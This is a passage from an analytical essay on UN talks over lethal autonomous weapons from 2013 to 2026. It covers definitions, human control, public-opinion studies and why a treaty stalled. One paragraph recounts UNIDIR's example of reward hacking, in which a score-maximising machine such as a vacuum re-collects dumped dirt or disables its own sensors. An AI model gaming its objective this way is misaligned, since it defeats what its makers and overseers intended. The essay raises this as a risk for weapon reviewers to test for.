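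But few delegations had said it was. The main question was whether a weapon that people had launched should pick its own targets, and the empty hangar has no bearing on that. Roff herself thought that repeating "a human is in the loop" made it harder to see what was wrong with autonomous weapons, because people will always be somewhere in the loop. *Human Element in the use of lethal force* (Segev 2019), an Israeli statement to the GGE, made this kind of claim when it said that humans "will always be in charge" of developing and acquiring LAWS. That is true, but it would also be true of a weapon that hunted people for a week with nobody watching. Segev added that the person who decides to use the weapon should, where the law requires it, limit it to a set area or time.

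Israel also applied its realism unevenly. Yaron called the weapons "futuristic" and cited this as one reason for a careful and incremental approach. Yet Israeli industry was already selling the Harpy, which fits the ICRC and American definitions of an autonomous weapon. In the next paragraph, Yaron suggested that the group look further into the possible humanitarian and military benefits of future LAWS, which were as speculative as the dangers. Earlier in the talks, according to the Carnegie Council, Israel and the United States had been the only states to say openly that they might acquire fully autonomous weapons. That gives them a motive for dismissing frightening scenarios, though it does not make the dismissal wrong.

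Russia's objection was broader. In 2018, Stop Killer Robots reports, it called the deliberations themselves "extremely premature and speculative".

The most vivid picture of the future at that first meeting came from a government. China's delegate described "fearless" machines replacing soldiers, robots fighting one another and people, and wars breaking out more often because attackers would face fewer consequences at home. It would also become harder to tell war from peace. He urged delegates not to "build the fence after the sheep have been eaten", which inspired Acheson's headline "Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?", a reference to Philip K. Dick's novel about androids. China's scenario is dystopian, but again the machines obey. The next April, China defined LAWS as weapons that evolve beyond human expectations, which the robots in its own scenario did not need to do.

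UNIDIR's 2017 primer noted that people disagreed about how urgent the problem was because some imagined "smarter" versions of existing weapons and others imagined "actual intelligent robotic soldiers". In technical terms, it explained, the first group was worried about narrow AI in weapons and the second about artificial general intelligence. Two delegates could therefore hear the same briefing and sincerely disagree by decades about how much time was left.

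UNIDIR added that the far end of the spectrum, which it called "Terminator-type scenarios", might be easier to define and regulate than gradual progress from today's weapons. A better guidance system lets a munition go longer without contact, and a better battery lets it circle for longer. Neither step looks alarming, and it is hard to say when the munition becomes something new. High-threshold definitions describe machines that everyone can recognise, which helps to explain why they attracted even governments with nothing to hide.

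UNIDIR raised one idea from the debate about superintelligence that did belong in the talks. A machine that maximises a score may do so in a way its makers never wanted. UNIDIR's example was a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for picking up dirt, which might tip the same dirt out and collect it again endlessly, or break its own sensors so that it no longer detected any. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on AI has a similar example. UNIDIR then asked whether an autonomous weapon should maximise objectives taken, lives saved or damage done per unit of explosive. Averaging such goals when they conflict might produce a worse attack than following any one of them. Warnings about superintelligence often start from this problem, but simple machines can have it too, and a weapons reviewer could test for it.

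### Do films change minds?

Bareis and Bächle write that portrayals like HAL and the Terminator shape "the public and political perceptions" of autonomous weapons, but they give no data for this. Several researchers have looked for such data, at least on public perceptions.

Public opinion has some legal weight in this debate. The Martens Clause of 1899 holds that where no specific law applies, humane principles and "the dictates of the public conscience" still protect people. Opponents of autonomous weapons have argued that widespread public revulsion is evidence of what that conscience dictates. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter commissioned a YouGov survey of about 1,000 Americans, and some 55 percent opposed the weapons. If this opposition came from films, or disappeared when lightly challenged, the legal argument would look weaker.

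In *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), Kevin Young and Carpenter used a survey experiment to test whether films influence Americans' views of fully autonomous weapons. Respondents who reported seeing more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to the weapons. For the experimental part, the researchers reminded some respondents of popular culture before asking for their opinion. This reminder strengthened the link between films and opposition among the heaviest consumers of science fiction.

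The researchers controlled only the reminder, not whether people had grown up watching films like *The Terminator*. The link between viewing and opposition may therefore run the other way, or both may come from a general unease about machines. The experiment does support a narrower conclusion, that reminding people who already know these films of them just before asking the question affects their answers. Campaigners who say "killer robots" are presumably also bringing the films to mind, but the study measured only survey answers, and nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

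In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz, Scharre's co-author, used two survey experiments to test how firmly Americans opposed autonomous weapons. He described different circumstances to different respondents. When people read that other countries or armed groups were developing the weapons, they became significantly more willing for the United States to develop them. They also became much more willing to use them if that would protect American troops. Horowitz concluded that researchers should be modest in their claims about what the public thinks of weapons it has never seen. Although he did not study films, his results give reason to doubt both confident appeals to the public conscience and confident claims that films have settled public opinion.

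Ingvild Bode and Shimona Mohan studied the question outside the United States in "From the Reel to the Real", a chapter of *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (Bächle and Bareis, 2025). In January 2023 they used YouGov to survey 510 adults in India, in English. They described four kinds of story about AI in war, using a scheme they borrowed, and asked which ones people knew. "Dominance" stories are about using AI to gain power over others, "uprising" stories about machines that turn on people, "alienation" stories about losing human contact, and "gratification" stories about machines that satisfy our wishes. Of the 510 respondents, 395 knew the dominance story and 292 knew the gratification story, the least familiar of the four.

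When respondents were asked which story had most influenced their thinking, 35 percent chose dominance, 25 percent uprising, 19 percent alienation and 16 percent gratification, while only 5 percent said that none had. More respondents therefore chose the story about people using machines against other people than the one about robots revolting, which is roughly the order of danger implied by the 2015 letter.

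When Bode and Mohan asked what these stories left out, respondents often named Indian films, especially *Robot* (2010), *Ra.One* (2011) and *2.0* (2018). In *Robot*, a scientist builds a humanoid, Chitti, to replace soldiers, and Chitti becomes a mass murderer only after a rival installs a malicious chip. Like *The Terminator*, the film has an army of killer machines, but a human made them malicious. In *2.0*, the robots end up serving the government.

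Self-reported influence is weak evidence because people are not good at knowing what changed their minds. People asked which story influenced them most are also likely to pick one, even when they can answer "none". The survey had no comparison group, and because it was in English, it missed most people in India. Bode and Mohan did not claim their evidence was stronger than this, and they interpreted the answers without running statistical tests on them.

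### From publics to diplomats

None of these researchers surveyed the delegates in Geneva, and there are good reasons not to apply the results to them. A respondent in India spent three or four minutes on the questions, alone and with nothing at stake. A delegate speaks from instructions approved by foreign and defence ministries, often with a military lawyer present, and may have had years of technical briefings. A reminder of *The Terminator* is unlikely to affect a delegate's statement the way it affected survey answers.

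Nearly all of Bode and Mohan's Indian respondents said that stories had shaped their thinking, and a quarter named the robot uprising as the most influential. But later that year India voted against the General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons, and Bode and Mohan describe its government as tacitly endorsing the development of such weapons while strict international rules are lacking.

*Slaughterbots* would be the best case for testing whether fiction affected the talks, because delegates saw it during a meeting. The campaign's list of states that supported a ban grew from 19 to 22 by the end of that week, with Brazil, Iraq and Uganda joining. But governments seldom settle such a position in a few days, and nobody has shown that the film influenced these three. Interviews with delegates, or the instructions their capitals sent them, might show whether it did, but public opinion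 polls will not.

Fiction could still affect diplomacy indirectly. If films make voters uneasy, politicians may find it useful to condemn killer robots, as Germany's coalition did, and leave their diplomats to define the term. Fiction also gives opponents of a treaty something easy to dismiss, as the American and Israeli remarks show, whatever the speakers privately believed.

### What the name was for

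Campaigners have a reasonable defence of the term "killer robots", and the timing is their best evidence. ICRAC had been warning about autonomous weapons since 2009, and in 2010 Philip Alston, Heyns's predecessor, raised robotic weapons in a report to the General Assembly, with little result. *Losing Humanity* came out in November 2012, and by November 2013 the CCW had agreed to take up the subject, which was very fast by the standards of disarmament. Ordinary people can also understand "killer robots" at once, unlike "emerging technologies in the area of LAWS".

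The explanation in Carpenter's book *"Lost" Causes* (2014) fits the timing about as well. She argued that new humanitarian issues take off when one of the few well-connected organisations adopts them, and autonomous weapons were one of her cases. On her account, Human Rights Watch's decision to take up the subject mattered a great deal because the organisation had contacts and experience from earlier campaigns against landmines and cluster bombs. The phrase "killer robots" was in use before 2012, when diplomats were paying no attention to the issue. The name and Human Rights Watch's involvement probably both helped, but there is no way to test what would have happened in 2013 with a duller name.

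The name does have a drawback, because campaigners have had to keep bringing up science fiction in order to deny that killer robots belong to it. In August 2018 Rasha Abdul Rahim said in Amnesty International's *UN: Decisive action needed to ban killer robots* that they were "no longer the stuff of science fiction". She gave sensible examples, drones with AI and "automated guns that can choose their own targets".

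Inside the talks, the campaigners used much drier language. In November 2017 ICRAC proposed to define autonomous weapons as ones that, once launched, "can select targets and apply violent force without meaningful human control". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots asked states to say where they drew the line as autonomy in weapons increased. Apart from the campaign's name, these statements contained nothing about machines that think for themselves.

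## Human control as a way around the definition

In 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 began promoting "meaningful human control", which became the most successful of the campaigners' drier phrases. It let delegations discuss what a person must know, decide and be able to stop when a weapon uses force, while they still disagreed about how clever or independent a machine had to be to count as an autonomous weapon.

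### Control and judgement

At the CCW's meeting of experts in April 2016, Richard Moyes of Article 36 divided meaningful human control into four elements, which Acheson recorded:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
- Its users have accurate information about the outcome they want, the technology and the context of use.
- People exercise judgement and act in time, and could intervene in time.
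- Somebody is accountable to a certain standard.

Only the first element describes the machine. One crew could send a Harpy for an hour over a stretch of sea where the only radars belong to enemy warships, and another could send the same model for half a day over a city with an airport. The drone would work the same way both times, but only the first crew would know what the drone would find. That crew might have meaningful control, while the second would probably lack it.

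Moyes also offered a working definition of autonomous weapons as systems with elements of autonomy "operating without meaningful human control". It has the same flaw as Norway's definition, because nobody can say which weapons it covers before deciding how much control is enough. Article 36 admitted in its paper for the meeting that the four elements do not settle that question, and presented them as a framework for states to work out an answer.

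The United States preferred the standard in its own directive, under which the people who command and operate a weapon must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. It told the 2016 meeting that there was no "one size fits all" standard for control and that policy had to be flexible.

A person can exercise either judgement or control over an attack without the other. A gunner who fires an unguided shell may have judged the target carefully, but cannot control the shell once it leaves the barrel. An officer who approves every name on a computer-generated list controls each strike, but may use almost no judgement. In a 2018 working paper, the United States argued that focusing on control would obscure the real challenge of making sure that machines do what their commanders and operators intend. Homing missiles support this argument because the crew does not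 steer them, yet they are more likely than unguided bombs to hit the intended target.

Acheson objected that the American phrase left it unclear how much judgement an attack needs, and even whether any control would apply to individual attacks. The objection is fair, because a state that sets its own "appropriate" level can hardly fail to meet it. But the American objection to a single standard also has some merit. A rule strict enough for a drone searching for targets in a city would stop a ship's gun from firing in the seconds it has to react. A rule that varied with the circumstances would avoid this problem, but it would be nearly as flexible as the American one.

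### No technical threshold

The United States was also doubtful about definitions. Its working paper for the GGE's first meeting, *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), argued that the group did not need a specific working definition and should identify characteristics instead.

The United Nations report on the group's 2018 session gives three reasons why it would be difficult to set a general threshold of autonomy using technical criteria alone. Autonomy is a spectrum, people's understanding of it changes as technology advances, and different functions of one weapon can have different degrees of it. A drone may land by itself and need a little help to follow a lorry, while its pilot decides whether to fire. Anyone drafting a threshold would have to choose which of these abilities counts, and that choice might seem outdated a few years later. The delegations disagreed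 about whether they needed a working definition at all, but they agreed that the CCW had to focus on the human element in the use of force and on how people and machines interact.

The "sunrise slide" used by the group's chair, Gill, listed the points at which people interact with a weapon. These ran from political direction before development, through research, testing, deployment and training, to using or aborting the weapon and the assessment afterwards. This widened the subject to include ministers, engineers and testers as well as the person who launches the weapon. It also made it easier for a state to claim that people were in control at some stage, as Israel did in 2019 when it said that humans would always be in charge of developing and acquiring LAWS.

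The eleven guiding principles of 2019 are equally broad. Ten of them came from the 2018 report. These ten hold that humanitarian law applies fully, that people remain responsible because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine, and that states must ensure accountability through a responsible chain of human command and control. States developing or acquiring such weapons must determine whether international law would prohibit their use. They should also consider the risks of hacking, proliferation and acquisition by terrorists, and assess and reduce risks during design and testing. Another principle asks states to consider how the technology might help them comply with humanitarian law, which suited governments that expected autonomous weapons to be more accurate than soldiers. The other three of the ten protect peaceful uses, call the CCW an appropriate forum, and warn against anthropomorphising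 the technology.

The only principle added in 2019 concerns "human-machine interaction", which should ensure that weapons comply with the law. This interaction may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, and its extent depends on the operational context and the capabilities of the weapon as a whole. Both sides could accept the word "interaction" because it did not commit anyone to control over a particular attack. None of the eleven principles defines LAWS.

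The principle against anthropomorphising was the closest the group came to a ruling on killer robots. In a statement to the GGE, the United States (2020) explained that treating the machine as an agent could wrongly suggest that the people who use it are less responsible. It added that its own definitions focus on people's ability to rely on an autonomous weapon to select and engage targets. On this view, autonomy is a way of relying on a tool, and the question is whether the commander was right to rely on it.

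### Two tiers

Under a two-tier approach, states prohibit some autonomous weapons and set conditions for using the rest. The ICRC recommended this in 2021, proposing bans on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and limits on all others. China's 2022 division into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" weapons also has two tiers, but it puts very few weapons in the first. In 2016, Switzerland thought it was premature to draw a line between acceptable and unacceptable systems. A decade later, its delegate described the approach as "clear prohibitions of certain systems and effective regulations of others" and made keeping it one of his three tests for the final report, according to a machine-generated transcript from the United Nations (2026).

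The approach made the definition much less contentious, because a state could accept that its own weapons were autonomous weapons without accepting a ban on them. UNIDIR had advised separating the definition from the question of a ban in 2017, and by September 2025 even France, which had proposed one of the narrowest definitions, was doing so. According to Varella (2025), in *Make It or Break It*, a campaigners' newsletter on that month's session, the French delegation said that the characterisation "should remain wide reaching". Several other delegations made the same argument, pointing out that including a weapon in the characterisation does not prohibit it.

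In the December 2025 version of the rolling text from the GGE on LAWS, the first tier has three prohibitions on use, most or all of which already exist in humanitarian law. States may not use LAWS that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering by nature, or that nobody could use lawfully for some other reason. They also may not use LAWS whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires, or direct LAWS at civilians. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC accepted the draft as a basis for negotiations but wanted a future treaty to do more than restate existing law. So states that agree on "two tiers" may still disagree about whether the first tier should contain any new prohibition.

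The second tier sets out what armed forces should do with weapons they may keep. According to Digital Watch's summary, the GGE's 2023 report had already mentioned limits on targets, duration and geographical scope. The December 2025 text adds that a human should assess the legal obligations, in particular the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. States should train their operators, give them interfaces they can understand, and guard against biased data sets and automation bias.

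Negotiators had moved from describing a machine to regulating how armed forces use it, and the last drafts went further in this direction. The December version also had a paragraph telling states not to manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer LAWS that nobody could use lawfully. In September 2026 the chair deleted the paragraph on this subject. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and he feared that "should" would weaken duties that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Human Rights Watch noted in *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) that the final report also lost its references to design and development.

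### The characterisation, piece by piece

States still had to say which weapons the rules applied to. In the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing for other states, the chair listed the main disputes: whether the rules covered existing defensive systems, what role a human operator had to play, and whether to distinguish lethal from non-lethal weapons. The wording changed several times in the last year. The table compares the version delegations debated in September 2025, the December 2025 version, and paragraph 25 of the report they adopted in September 2026. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an EJIL: Talk! post by the international lawyer Aurel Sari, quotes that paragraph in full.

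| | September 2025 | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What LAWS consist of | An "integrated combination" of weapons and components | A "functionally integrated combination" | Weapons and components "operating together" |
| What they can do | "Select and engage" a target | "Identify, select, and engage" a target | Identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" |
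| Who does not intervene | "A human user" | "A human operator" | "A human being operating the system" |

#### Combination

An autonomous weapon can consist of a launcher, a radar some distance away and the computer that connects them. The phrase about functional integration limited what counted as part of the "system". In Sari's example, a military weather station sends data to a missile battery. The station would not have been part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without the data.

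The chair told delegations that "operating together" meant the same as the term it replaced, which they might understand differently. Sari doubts this. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, a second may confirm it and any of several launchers may fire, in an arrangement that changes with the circumstances, so it may be impossible to say in advance what the weapon consists of. Equipment and software that are not weapons might then need a legal review because they could feed into an autonomous attack. Even software that recommends targets might become part of an autonomous weapon if it passed them straight to one, with no officer in between.

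#### Capable

The words "is capable of" in the final version settle several old arguments. On the last day of the talks, the chair put on record how the group understood them, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the session. The characterisation does not depend on the purpose a weapon was designed for or on its primary function. The group had considered proposals of that kind and not adopted them. The Kargu-2 therefore counts even under remote control, provided that it can attack alone. The British government had feared this kind of result in 2024.

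#### Loss of life

For a decade delegations had argued over the word "lethal" in LAWS. Varella lists China, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Russia, Ukraine and the United States among those that wanted to keep it because it was in the group's mandate. Many others, including Brazil, Norway and Switzerland, replied that humanitarian law does not classify weapons by lethality and that an autonomous weapon can also injure people or destroy objects. However, the United States' own directive, which CNAS (2023) annotated, covers both lethal and non-lethal force.

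The December version dealt with the dispute in a subparagraph, under which a weapon still counts even if it can be used without killing anyone, for instance to damage an object. The final version moved "loss of life" into the main sentence. On its own, this wording could seem to exclude a weapon until it kills somebody. The chair's statement rules out that reading, because "is capable of" also applies to how the weapon engages its target, so the test is whether the weapon could kill.

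#### Without intervention

The characterisation uses the word "intervention" without qualification. An operator who approves a strike has therefore intervened, even after only a few seconds' thought, and the weapon falls outside the characterisation. Phalanx falls within it when a sailor stands beside the gun but never touches the switch. The drafters left the quality of human involvement to the rules on judgement and control, and so avoided the circularity in Norway's and Moyes's definitions.

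### What it means to identify a target

The longest argument about the characterisation in 2025 was over the verb "identify". The draft that delegations debated that September omitted the word, which had appeared in earlier drafts. Several delegations wanted only "select and engage", while a few insisted on restoring "identify". RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore whose researchers observed the session, reports that delegations also disagreed about whether a weapon had to perform all three functions to qualify.

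They turned out to be using the word in two ways. Some meant recognising an object that matches a target profile, and others meant developing the profile.

The Harpy, whose operators choose only the kind of target, shows how much depended on the meaning of "identify". If identifying means recognising a match, the Harpy identifies, selects and engages its target, and the characterisation covers it. If identifying means working out what to look for, the operators did that before launch, so the Harpy lacks one of the three functions and falls outside the characterisation. Phalanx and a drone with a frozen classifier for tanks would fall outside it too. Nearly the only weapon still covered would be one that, for example, watched a road for a week, decided for itself that a certain kind of van was carrying ammunition, and began destroying such vans. The ICRC warned the session that, on the second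 reading, all LAWS might need the ability to pre-set "their own target profile".

This repeated the old high threshold on a smaller scale. In 2016 France had imagined a machine that chose targets by criteria its programmers had never set. Now a delegation that disliked a broad characterisation could narrow it in a similar way through its reading of one verb. Varella does not say that any delegation intended this. RSIS attributes the dispute to differing interpretations, which is plausible because both meanings of the verb are ordinary English.

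On the last day of the session, the chair proposed a compromise drafted by the ICRC that restored "identify" and explained it in a subparagraph. France thought that defining "identify" might fail, as the attempt to define lethality had, and some other delegations wanted more discussion. According to *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026), the next version included the word again. Under its new subparagraph A, a weapon still meets the definition when a human operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)", so the definition covers the Harpy.

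The final report also deals with the opposite case. Suppose an officer marks four rocket launchers on a screen and sends a group of munitions that divide the launchers among themselves. The chair distinguished such a "specific group of targets", chosen by the people planning or carrying out the attack, from a category within which the weapon chooses what to attack. Only weapons that choose within a category are sure to fall within the characterisation. The United States had made almost the same distinction in its 2023 directive.

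Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, thinks the argument over verbs cannot settle much. Like Ekelhof, he treats target selection as a process in stages, most of which people perform, so even a truly autonomous weapon does not identify or select targets entirely on its own. He suggests looking at how the operator and the system divide the work, which is close to asking about control.

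### What became of the high-threshold features

Most of the features that once narrowed the definitions of LAWS are still in the December 2025 text, but as faults to prevent rather than criteria a weapon must meet to count as LAWS. In 2018 China counted a weapon as LAWS only if nobody could terminate it. Under the 2025 text, states should make sure that they can deactivate LAWS in time, or that the weapons destroy or neutralise themselves. France's definition required the absence of any link with the chain of command, and states should now operate LAWS under a responsible chain of command. China's definition also described a weapon that kills regardless of conditions and targets, which the first prohibition now covers. France, China and Germany had all mentioned learning, which the text addresses through a measure against weapons that change their own mission parameters.

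The British requirement that a weapon understand its commander's intent and Germany's criterion of "self-awareness" have both disappeared. Both concerned the machine's internal workings, and neither specified anything for a commander to do.

The December text leaves out AI and mentions machine learning only in the measure on mission parameters. It does not use the word "unpredictable" either, but it bans the use of weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate. The July 2026 draft went further. According to the ICRC, one paragraph required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in how LAWS operate. The chair acknowledged that some delegations did not regard these as agreed terms in humanitarian law, and tried to save the paragraph by explaining what they meant. The final report contains none of the four terms, and Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States,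 among others, for weakening the text.

This loss matters most for weapons that use machine learning, whose mistakes reviewers often cannot explain. Although the text was technology-neutral, the deleted paragraph was the part most relevant to these weapons. It also contained most of Moyes's first element of control, since people have little control over a weapon whose behaviour they cannot predict.

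### Is control any clearer than autonomy?

A sceptic could say that the negotiators replaced one vague term with another. The December text calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American term "judgement" with the campaigners' term "control" and adds a qualifier that lets the standard vary. RSIS reports that some states opposed the phrase as ambiguous. Its supporters replied that it was not yet an established principle of humanitarian law, but that the group should be willing to develop the law.

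On the final evening, Turkey put on record its view that references to control and judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. A state that accepts the word "control" on these terms makes no new commitment. Campaigners would probably also have rejected the Dutch view of 2017 that planning an attack well is enough for meaningful control.

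Article 36 wanted human control over individual attacks, but Moyes warned in 2016 that autonomous weapons could expand what counts as an attack. If a single attack can last a week and cover a province, a commander can control every attack while knowing very little about what the weapon hits.

Much of the disagreement did move from the meaning of autonomy to the meaning of control, but it became easier to negotiate. Two delegates who cannot agree on whether a Harpy's crew has meaningful control can still discuss whether it should circle for two hours or nine, how large an area it may search and what it may strike. They could not have bargained over self-awareness in that way. However, the text asks states to limit the duration, area and number of engagements without giving figures, so a state that let its drones search for targets for a month could say that it had set a limit.

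Sari's paper also raises a legal question about control. Those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. If a Harpy finds a radar four hours after launch, it is unclear when anybody verified that radar. The ICRC suggests that the crew must do all the verifying before launch. Sari argues that the duty applies to the specific person or object that the weapon will strike, so nobody can fully discharge it until the weapon has found its target. If he is right, good planning is not enough, and either a person must check the target later or the machine must do part of the verification. Lawyers can test these positions against particular weapons, which they could not do with a definition based on a machine that did not exist.

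Some possible rules are easy to understand whatever one thinks "autonomy" or "control" means. In August 2026 the ICRC asked for a ban on LAWS that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact. It also wanted to restore a limit from earlier drafts, under which armed forces could use LAWS only against things that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, because other targets can stop being military ones. A civilian bus that carries troops in the morning may be an ordinary bus again by the time a weapon finds it. Neither rule was in the July draft.

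## Did the confusion stall agreement?

The rules that the ICRC asked for in August 2026 were easy to understand, and delegations left them out anyway. That is awkward for anyone who thinks the Geneva talks stalled because states could not agree what an autonomous weapon was. Written out, that view is an argument with three premises:

1. States meant incompatible things by "autonomous weapon".
2. States need a shared definition before they can negotiate a treaty.
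3. Without the confusion, states would have agreed sooner.

Most supporters of new rules wanted the CCW's parties to give the GGE a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol, so "agreement" here means agreement on that mandate. A political declaration, or a treaty among willing states outside the CCW, would have needed fewer states to agree, and the confusion may have affected those options differently.

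### Confusion or disagreement?

States used the term in incompatible ways. The ICRC's definition covered the Harpy, while the French, British and Chinese definitions did not. But if delegates already know that they mean different things by it, explaining the term will not help them.

Russia, for example, called the working definitions "theoretical, contemplative, and incomplete" at the GGE's first meeting in November 2017, according to Acheson, and pointed to the disagreement over whether the weapons already existed. It then rejected the ICRC's approach of defining the weapons by their critical functions. Russia argued that machines already targeted better than people, so a definition based on targeting would imply that states wanted to return the task to people. Russia was not sure it wanted that, so it asked for a definition that did not mention targeting. This argument suggests that Russia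 understood the ICRC's definition but disliked its implications. The British government used similar reasoning when it refused to adopt a definition in 2024.

The 2025 dispute over "identify" did arise from confusion. Delegations were using the verb in two senses, and the drafters settled the matter within about three months of the ICRC pointing this out. The larger ambiguities lasted much longer, although UNIDIR had explained most of them to delegations in 2017. This suggests that disagreement, not confusion, kept them going.

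Some of the trouble was honest confusion. As UNIDIR had found, people in the debate pictured very different machines, and many governments did not know the technology well enough to notice. Participants did use incompatible meanings, but only some of those differences came from confusion.

### Must the definition come first?

China held the second premise most plainly, calling a definition the "precondition" for everything else in its 2016 paper. But without offering a definition, it asserted in the same paper that LAWS cannot weigh civilian harm against military gain, cannot effectively tell soldiers from civilians, and would make wars more frequent. It also supported a binding protocol.

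*Failure to define killer robots means failure to regulate them*, from the Danish Institute for International Studies, draws a similar lesson from the 2017 meeting. It reports that states spent most of the five days disagreeing over how to define autonomy, and argues that the lack of a basic agreement harmed every state. It recommends a functional approach, like the ICRC's, to get the talks moving. But it also says that the competing definitions reflected states' technological capabilities and strategic interests, and that the military powers had shown little interest in binding rules. If so, a better definition alone would not have been enough to produce agreement.

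The idea that confusion stalled agreement has some sense to it, because a government asked to give up a category of weapons will want to know what is in it. At least 20 states at the 2017 meeting wanted a prohibition, but Britain said it was "too early" for a ban because nobody had defined the weapons. Israel said it was "too early" to define them. Acheson called this a catch-22 for anyone who insists on consensus. Each position was consistent on its own, but a group that needed both delegations could not ban the weapons before defining them, and could not start defining them until they were less futuristic. By then armies would own them, and governments would have more to give up.

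Egypt answered that states had not defined blinding lasers before they began work on banning them. Protocol IV, which the CCW's parties adopted in 1995, does define them, but negotiators worked out the definition while writing the protocol. It covers laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness and sets how poor a victim's eyesight must be to count as blindness. It excludes lasers that blind someone by accident while doing another job, such as measuring the range to a target. Blinding lasers were a fairly easy case, though, because they had one objectionable purpose and few armed forces depended on them.

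The treaty on cluster munitions is a better precedent, because states disagreed much more about what to include. Cluster munitions scatter smaller bombs over an area, and many of these fail to explode and kill civilians later. In Oslo in February 2007, 46 states committed to conclude a treaty in 2008 banning cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians", without saying which ones those were. Some governments hoped to keep models they considered reliable. Britain was one of them until its prime minister, Gordon Brown, gave them up during the final talks in Dublin in May 2008.

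The definition came out of those Dublin talks. It exempts a weapon that carries fewer than ten submunitions, provided that each weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and has electronic devices to destroy or disable it if it fails. Several European armies had artillery shells of this kind and kept them. The shells look for their own targets after firing, so they would probably count as autonomous weapons under the ICRC's definition. Negotiators had protected weapons they wanted by writing an exemption, without needing to agree on it beforehand. Britain, which in 2017 wanted a definition before any ban, had joined the cluster munitions talks without one.

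Two differences weaken the precedent. The states in Oslo were arguing over where to draw a line among known weapons, whereas the weapons under discussion in 2017 ranged from a ship's gun to a self-aware machine, and a government could not guess which of its own weapons a ban might cover. Also, no state in Oslo had a veto, so when the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel stayed away, the others went ahead without them.

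The precedents show that states do not need a definition before they start negotiating. They can begin with a rough idea of the subject, as long as they have a definition by the time they finish the treaty. That idea can be rougher for a two-tier approach than for a total ban.

By September 2025, 42 states evidently thought they could settle the open questions of definition while negotiating. On the last day of that month's GGE session, Brazil told the group on their behalf that the chair's rolling text, although still a work in progress, was a "sufficient basis for negotiations". They were ready to negotiate on that basis within the CCW, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a page from Automated Decision Research, the monitoring project of the campaign for a treaty. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into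 details* (2025) records that delegations were still debating the characterisation of LAWS and the meaning of "context-appropriate human judgment and control" that same week.

### Vetoes, interests and mistrust

Arguing about definitions may still have delayed a treaty, even if states did not have to agree on a definition first. Whether it did depends on what else was blocking agreement. Three other explanations for the delay are common, and each leads to a different expectation about what states would do once they broadly agreed on which weapons they meant.

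| Explanation | What one would expect after states agree on a characterisation |
|---|---|
| Confusion over terms | The parties soon give the GGE a mandate to negotiate |
| The consensus rule | Large majorities in UN votes, but no mandate while any party objects |
| Military interests | States that want the weapons object to binding limits, however clearly worded |
| Mistrust between rivals | States hold back until their rivals accept the same limits and somebody can check them |

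The consensus rule cannot be the whole explanation. The parties adopted the protocol on blinding lasers under it, and the protocol on explosive remnants of war in 2003, but they have adopted none since. States need a reason to use a veto, but having one makes small disputes much more damaging. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* describes states at earlier CCW meetings refusing to confirm the rules of procedure, keeping observers out, and insisting on meeting informally. Finding a delegation willing to chair the 2026 review conference also seems to have been difficult. None of these disputes was about the meaning of autonomy.

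Military interests are a plausible explanation for the early opposition to a ban. In November 2017 Israel, Russia, Turkey, Britain and the United States restated their opposition, and Israel and the United States had openly said they might acquire fully autonomous weapons. India later voted against the General Assembly's 2023 resolution. But states that want the weapons do not always oppose rules. Stop Killer Robots pointed out that some supporters of the paper Brazil submitted to the parties in 2025 had declared a military interest in autonomous weapons. Interest is also hard to separate from belief. A government that expects autonomous weapons to hit fewer civilians than human soldiers would may oppose a treaty for humanitarian reasons, and it will probably be developing the weapons too.

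Mistrust is harder to document because diplomats seldom say in public that a rival will cheat. The British government came close in 2024 when it warned that hostile states would ignore any rules. China said in 2017 that a treaty negotiated outside the CCW without the "major players" would be "meaningless". Mistrust can also push a state towards a treaty. Pakistan asked in 2017 for the elements of a binding prohibition, perhaps because India, its larger neighbour, could afford more of the weapons. That is a guess, and ordinary military interest explains India's opposition just as well.

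Interests and mistrust give a state a reason to object, and the consensus rule lets that objection block agreement. Interests also affect the definitions, as Russia's argument about targeting shows. If a state proposes an odd definition because it does not want to be bound, that reluctance explains both the definition and the lack of a treaty, so fixing the definition will not produce a treaty.

### The closest thing to a test

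The closest available test of whether confusion stalled agreement is what happened after the terms became clearer. By December 2025 the GGE had provisional consensus on a functional characterisation, and in September 2026 it adopted a final version in a report that every delegation accepted. By then, Automated Decision Research counted over 70 states that supported using the elements as a basis for negotiations. If confusion had been the main obstacle, the review conference in November 2026 would have been the natural moment to start negotiations.

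States were considering several proposals for a new mandate. In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked for a protocol within a year. They proposed no specific prohibitions or restrictions and instead wanted negotiators to build on the elements the GGE had agreed, according to Løvold (2026) in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. In a later working paper, the seven wrote that states should settle the remaining issues by negotiating rather than repeating the debate. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the conference committee on the mandate, proposed a draft protocol by 2028.

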